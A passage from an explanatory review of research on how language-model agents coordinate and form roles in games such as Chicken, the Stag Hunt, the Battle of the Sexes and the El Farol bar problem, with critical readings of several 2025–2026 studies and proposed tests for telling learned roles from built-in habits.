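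The frozen agent in the second experiment is in the same position as the learners that faced a fixed opponent in the Battle of the Sexes. It adapts within each game, and its opponent can train on how it adapts. In mixed training, every learning agent adapts during each game and also learns, over many games, to exploit how its opponents adapt.

The results were similar across ten training runs, but the main experiments cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma and don't test a game in which the agents prefer different equilibria. The third step could turn out differently in such a game, because it depends on what the agents push each other to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both can give in to the pressure, and the result is mutual cooperation. In repeated Chicken, an agent that plays best replies will swerve for a partner that insists on going straight, so an agent trained against it would probably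 learn to insist. Two insistent agents might then keep crashing until one gave way, or they might learn to swerve together or take turns.

Slight evidence supports the more hopeful possibility. When Hutter replaced mutual prediction with a repeated game in which agents remembered the previous round, LOLA and SOS drivers swerved together more often over a wide range of look-ahead rates. But those agents learned by different rules than the sequence models, and neither experiment shows what in-context learners would do in Chicken.

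## Roles and conventions among language-model agents

Language models start a game with habits from their training text, which includes a great deal about Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Two copies of a model may therefore choose the same action, or two different models may take different roles, before they have any experience of each other. An experiment that finds a role or convention has to show whether it formed through interaction or was already present.

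A role or convention among language-model agents can come from three sources. A model may have a habit from pretraining or later tuning, which shows in the first round, before it has anything to react to. It may adapt within a conversation by using a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. This is the in-context learning described earlier, and the adaptation is lost if the record is erased. Or developers may train the model further on the game itself, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The earlier results about gradient learners describe this third kind of learning, but most experiments with language models leave the weights fixed.

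### Agreeing on what stands out

If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. People do much better by naming a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also have focal points. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, people had to pick any answer, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. The main comparison covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The models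 saw no partner and no earlier answers, so the experiment measured habits they already had.

The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Suppose 60% of answers go to one of four options, 20% to another and 10% to each of the remaining two. Two answers then match 42% of the time, and the score is about 1.7. Random answering would score 1, and perfect agreement would score 4.

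When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead narrowed when they were told to guess or to coordinate. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People told to pick may follow their personal tastes, while the models relied on cues such as the order of the options even when not asked to coordinate. Their high agreement on that task is therefore poor evidence that they were taking a partner into account.

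More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list, which works only if the partner sees the same list. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' scores to the human level or above, but one asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.

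Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with divided roles. In the Bargaining Table, two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. To agree, one player has to claim the disk and the other has to give it up. A natural rule is to give each disk to the closer player.

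The researchers paired GPT-oss models with choices recorded from students in an earlier experiment. With the basic prompt, the 20B and 120B models both averaged about 28.5. The students averaged 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, which performed about as well as a program that gave each disk to the closer player. The larger model may have used distance the way animals use order of arrival. But the students' choices were fixed in advance, so neither side could adapt to the other.

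### The Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes

In a study first circulated in 2023, Akata and colleagues had early language models play repeated two-action games. Mori and Johnson (2026) report in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that the models played poorly in games that need coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different events, and that GPT-4 could not keep to a simple convention of taking turns.

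Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write scenarios with the structure of well-known games, based on a catalogue of AI risks. They gave the scenarios to 15 models. Each model chose once as each player, with no earlier rounds to refer to. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the two choices produced the largest total payoff, for five of the models and on average.

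| | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 45% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 40% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 40% | 85% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 47% | 57% |

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who each tossed their own coin would meet half the time, so the average of 47% is no better than chance. In the Stag Hunt, GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-4o, while the small Qwen3 8B tied for the best score. In Chicken, most models usually gave way, but in these scenarios one driver giving way often produces as large a total as both doing so, so the score does not show whether the copies took different roles.

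Repeated play gives models more information to use when coordinating. The model copies in Kang's experiments coordinated well in the Battle of the Sexes when the method required them to predict each other's choices.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The models saw the full history of play, with neutral letters in place of the actions' names. Sixteen models, mainly cheaper ones, played one another and themselves five times in each game. Nine frontier models played each game only once against each of several fixed strategies.

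Cooperation varied enormously, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination rates were much more alike, between 62% and 85%. Affonso concludes that developers' models converge on coordination and differ in cooperation. But the coordination figure pools two versions each of the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes with a focal-point game and matching pennies, which is not a coordination game at all. It doesn't show whether a pair hunted stag or hare, or whose favourite event they attended. Also, a frontier model facing a fixed strategy can adapt to it, but the two cannot develop a convention together. (The reported trial counts do not add up either: the 16-model part has more trials than the whole study.)

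One trial per matchup is very little evidence for comparing models. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in single rounds of five games, including Chicken and the Stag Hunt, and repeated each matchup 300 times. The share of differences between models that they could detect levelled off only at about 150 repetitions.

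Larger groups of copies can agree easily. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B played 20 rounds of a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag was rewarded only if everyone did it. The agents reached the better convention, with everyone hunting stag, no matter how much they could see of one another's past actions. Large groups of people did much worse in the minimum-effort experiments, probably because people start with different expectations, whereas the copies shared a tendency to hunt stag.

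A population may also form a convention when no option is better than the others. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, reports that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of copies of one model settled on shared names without being told which to use. If the copies already prefer the same name, they need little coordination to agree on it.

### Identical agents that choose the same target

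Shared habits cause trouble when agents need to do different things. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a test called DivvyBench. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B must take eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. They choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Both see the remaining targets, the result of the last step and each other's past actions. Their prompts differ only in that one is called Leader and the other Follower.

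In one version of the test, each target needs exactly one agent, so if both agents choose the same target, neither gets it. In another, each target needs both agents at once. A third version mixes the two kinds of target. Each result below covers 150 episodes, and an episode succeeds only if the agents take all eight targets.

| Method | Targets for one agent | Targets for both agents | Mixture |
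|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly on the scene | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicting the other agent | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Agents that acted directly on the scene tended to choose the same target, which helped only when a target required both of them. When they had to choose different targets, predicting each other's choice helped, but not reliably. Suppose a red ball and a blue ball are left and red stands out more. Each agent expects the other to take red, so both go for blue and collide. If both then correct their predictions in the same way, they collide again on red. The two drivers who used fictitious play moved in lockstep in the same way.

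The agents predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90% of the time when they needed to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to separate, which is when they needed prediction more. Predicting could also keep apart agents that would otherwise have met. When several targets stood out equally, each agent broke the tie at random when predicting the other's choice, so the two sometimes ended up at different targets.

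Theory of Scene is a set of reasoning instructions that replaces the forecast with a plan for the whole team:

1. The agent works out whether the scene and the roles already say who does what.
2. It works out whether each target needs both agents, needs only one, or has stages that they must do in turn.
3. It then divides the work for the whole team and does the part that belongs to its role.

Two agents faced with a red ball and a blue ball might both list the balls alphabetically. If each ball needs one agent, the leader takes blue and the follower takes red. If each ball needs both agents, they both go to blue first. Because the agents are copies of the same model reasoning about the same scene, they usually arrive at the same plan without having to guess what the other is thinking, and their roles determine which part each one does.

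The plan alone is not enough for the agents to succeed. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description and removed the randomness from the model's output, the agents succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes with targets for one agent. Calling them A0 and A1 raised the success rate to 93%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Both pairs of labels carry the same information, so the difference between 93% and 100% comes from wording.

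Yuan and colleagues also tried giving both agents the same description and raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. The agents succeeded only about 12% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a difference between the agents. This holds for the temperature setting they used but is too strong as a general claim, because two agents that chose with equal probability among the remaining targets would finish in time in about 98% of runs. The models' choices must have stayed concentrated on a few targets even at a high temperature. Random choice would help little with targets that need both agents, however, and the agents would still have to recognise which kind of target they were facing.

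Agreement between copies can also depend on how the prompt presents the options. When Yuan and colleagues showed the two agents the targets in opposite orders, agents acting directly on the scene fell from 97% success to zero on targets that needed both agents. Agents using Theory of Scene still succeeded 93% of the time, often by sorting the targets by name. This supports the suspicion that some of the agreement Aharon and colleagues found came from the order of the options.

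The method also did well in two established tests. In GovSim, five agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, and the game ends early if they take too much. Groups using Theory of Scene lasted 85% of the possible rounds on average, compared with 32% for groups using the standard prediction method. In the cooking game Overcooked, pairs using Theory of Scene served 3.7 dishes per episode, compared with 3.1 for pairs using the standard method. Agents using the standard method did as well in Overcooked when they also worked out what the roles and the task required, as in the first two steps above, but in GovSim they lasted only 39% of the rounds.

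On DivvyBench, the method had similar success with three other models from different families. But Yuan and colleagues designed DivvyBench to expose this failure, and their instructions tell agents which kinds of target to look for. The agents also have little reason to compete for the leader's role. These results don't show whether models would let the same labels decide who goes straight in Chicken, where one role gets 40 and the other 0.

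### Crowded bars

In the El Farol problem, only some of the agents should go to the bar each time. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. The prompt gave the agents no goal and did not mention this limit. Each agent saw its own position, a short memory it had written, and messages from agents nearby. Only agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable.

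In all ten runs, attendance rose to the limit and settled slightly above it. Agents inside the bar stayed put in 77% of steps when it was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed put in 39% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 81% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting, but agents outside received no signal about crowding. The bar was usually crowded late in a run, so the difference may partly reflect which agents were still outside by then.

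Some agents showed signs of settling into lasting roles. A few remained outside until the end of a run, and those that had been in the bar longest before it became crowded were more likely to stay. Takata and colleagues also describe an altruistic role, in which an agent leaves to make room for others. Their only example is Agent 18, and one agent among 20 could behave this way by chance.

Mori and Johnson studied a version closer to the original problem. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. They could not communicate, but they saw recent attendance and their own results. An agent gained 1 by going when there was room or by staying away when it was too crowded, and otherwise lost 1. The 43 runs included six models, with smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 and larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini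 2.5 Pro.

The larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that each go at random, with a probability equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents. Three such agents would overcrowd a one-person bar 26% of the time, and four would overcrowd a two-person bar 31% of the time.

This is a reasonable standard for an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but the agents' instructions were to maximise their own payoff. Suppose three agents each go to a bar with probability *p*, and the bar has room for one. Going succeeds if both others stay away, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Staying away succeeds if both others go, which has probability *p*². At the random agents' rate of 1/3, these probabilities are 4/9 and 1/9, so each agent would gain by going more often. The probabilities are equal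 when *p* is 1/2, and the bar is then overcrowded half the time. With four agents and room for two, the same calculation shows that the bar is overcrowded 57% of the time.

The smaller models were therefore close to the symmetric equilibrium of the game, while the larger ones crowded the bar more than that equilibrium predicts. Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models may reason alike and move together, but they acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways. Takata and colleagues tested only one model, so the two studies do not show whether more capable models do better.

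The word "tribes" in Mori and Johnson's account is also misleading. They grouped 154 agents from all the runs by behaviour and called the three clusters aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. Nearly half the agents fell into the opportunistic cluster. But the agents did not know who else was playing, and many had been given a personality in their prompt, such as "You are cautious and prefer avoiding crowds". The clusters may largely reflect these instructions, and they don't show whether the agents in any one run sorted as Duffy and Hopkins's theorem predicts.

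Ilami and Heydari's El Farol game used ten identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B with no assigned personalities. Each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, and the researchers varied how many of the other agents' past actions it could also see. More visibility tended to lower the group's total payoff. Agents avoided what they had seen others do, so if they all saw a crowded bar, they could all stay away the next time.

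Among Duffy and Hopkins's human subjects, by contrast, seeing individual choices seemed to help groups sort into different roles. The language-model copies may have used that information mainly to predict what the others would do. This explanation is a guess, because Ilami and Heydari measured payoffs rather than whether particular agents kept the same action.

### Different parts without assigned roles

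El Kandoussi looked for roles in open-ended conversation. Groups of agents discussed a fictional project, such as a food-delivery app with a fixed budget. The prompt gave each agent only its own name and the names of the others. The baseline groups mixed seven models, including versions of Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and Kimi. In another condition, each group consisted of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These two conditions had 21 runs each, out of 208 across all conditions.

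Two other language models labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, including leading and agreeing. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' profiles, meaning how often each agent showed each kind of behaviour. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical profiles, the mixed groups averaged 0.56 and the groups of copies averaged 0.85. Using the models' real names instead of neutral ones raised the mixed groups' similarity to 0.77, and giving no instructions raised it to 0.89.

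El Kandoussi concludes that the differences emerge from interaction, because only 4% of messages from agents working alone had any of the five labels, compared with 64% in groups. But an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or lead, so a model could have a fixed tendency to agree that appears only in a group. Copies of the same model also behaved similarly, which suggests that much of the difference came from mixing models. The experiment shows that different models contribute differently to a discussion, which may be useful to designers, but it doesn't establish that a group created the roles.

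One of the agents in the mixed groups returned only error messages because its provider had withdrawn the model. In the 21 baseline runs, other agents responded to its absence 13 times. Eight times they only remarked on it, and five times they took over or reassigned its work. This is closer to a change of role, since the agents were reacting to a gap in the group, but it was rare.

Mao and Perrault (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* by changing the agents' weights. In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a team reward for eating apples, which grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Each agent sees a text description of its surroundings. Without training, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters failed completely. It fired its cleaning beam in about 96% of decisions, often in the wrong direction, and never turned to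 face the dirt.

Mao and Perrault first simplified the agents' decisions by having them pick from a menu of feasible tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch, rather than choose each movement. A program carried out the chosen task. The agents then trained by reinforcement learning. They all used the same frozen base model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that only that agent's training changed.

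When each of the seven agents had its own adapter, some came to specialise in cleaning and others in eating, although no prompt assigned these jobs. When they all shared one adapter, they became more alike. Mao and Perrault explain that the shared adapter averages the conflicting changes that cleaners and eaters need. With separate weights, small differences between the agents can grow, as they do between the two drivers in Chicken.

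Agents can also settle into roles in which one does all the work. In one Overcooked layout, a trained team earned a high reward even though one agent cooked and delivered while its partner stood idle. The same training method produced a team in which both agents worked when the layout required them to pass ingredients to each other. The team's reward does not measure how the agents divide the work, so Mao and Perrault recommend also recording what each agent does.

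### Telling a role from a habit

Mammadli and colleagues' results show that a model's habit can easily look like a role. In single rounds of Chicken, the Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters took the risky action, going straight, 96% of the time, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters never did. If the 8B and 3B models played each other repeatedly and kept to these habits, the 8B model would go straight and the 3B model would swerve almost every time. With the Chicken payoffs used here, the 8B model would average 39.6 and the 3B model 1.2.

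But neither would have learned anything from the other. Changing the partners would immediately reveal their habits. Two copies of the 8B model would crash in about 92% of rounds and average −26 each, while the 3B and 30B models would both swerve every time.

Several changes together can separate the possible causes of a stable difference between two agents whose weights are fixed:

| Change | If it is a model's habit | If a label or position decides | If the agents learned it in the conversation |
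|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the agents' labels and positions | Each model acts as before | The roles swap | Each agent keeps its role while it has its record of play |
| Erase the record of play | Each model acts as before | The roles stay the same | The agents have to settle their roles again |
| Pair two agents that both went straight | Both go straight | The new labels decide | One may back down after some crashes |

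Using copies of one model removes initial differences in habit, but the runs still need repeating because a single run, like the one with Agent 18, gives almost no evidence of whether either copy has an advantage. If neither does, each should take the risky role in about half of the runs. In 20 runs, a particular copy would take it 15 or more times by chance only about 2% of the time.

Agents with separately trained weights need a further test, because training can build a role into an agent's weights. A researcher could move the adapter of an agent that cleans in Cleanup to another agent's starting position. If the agent still cleans, its role is in its weights. Repeating the training from scratch would show whether the agent in the same starting position becomes a cleaner each time.

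These swaps don't show whether a model has recognised a famous game. Affonso replaced the action names with letters, but the description of the payoffs was still recognisable. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through the ninth round of the cooperation games, then never in the tenth and final round. This closely matches the textbook account of how a player with a reputation to protect should behave, and the model might have learned it from text about such games. Takata and colleagues found that changing "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" made no fundamental difference. But when the bar became a library, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in, so the setting affected their behaviour.

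A stricter test would keep a familiar story but change the payoffs. Researchers could describe two drivers approaching each other, as in Chicken, but make matching the other's action the best choice, as in the Stag Hunt. Agents responding to the payoffs would learn to choose the same action, while agents following a habit associated with Chicken would keep giving way or splitting into roles.
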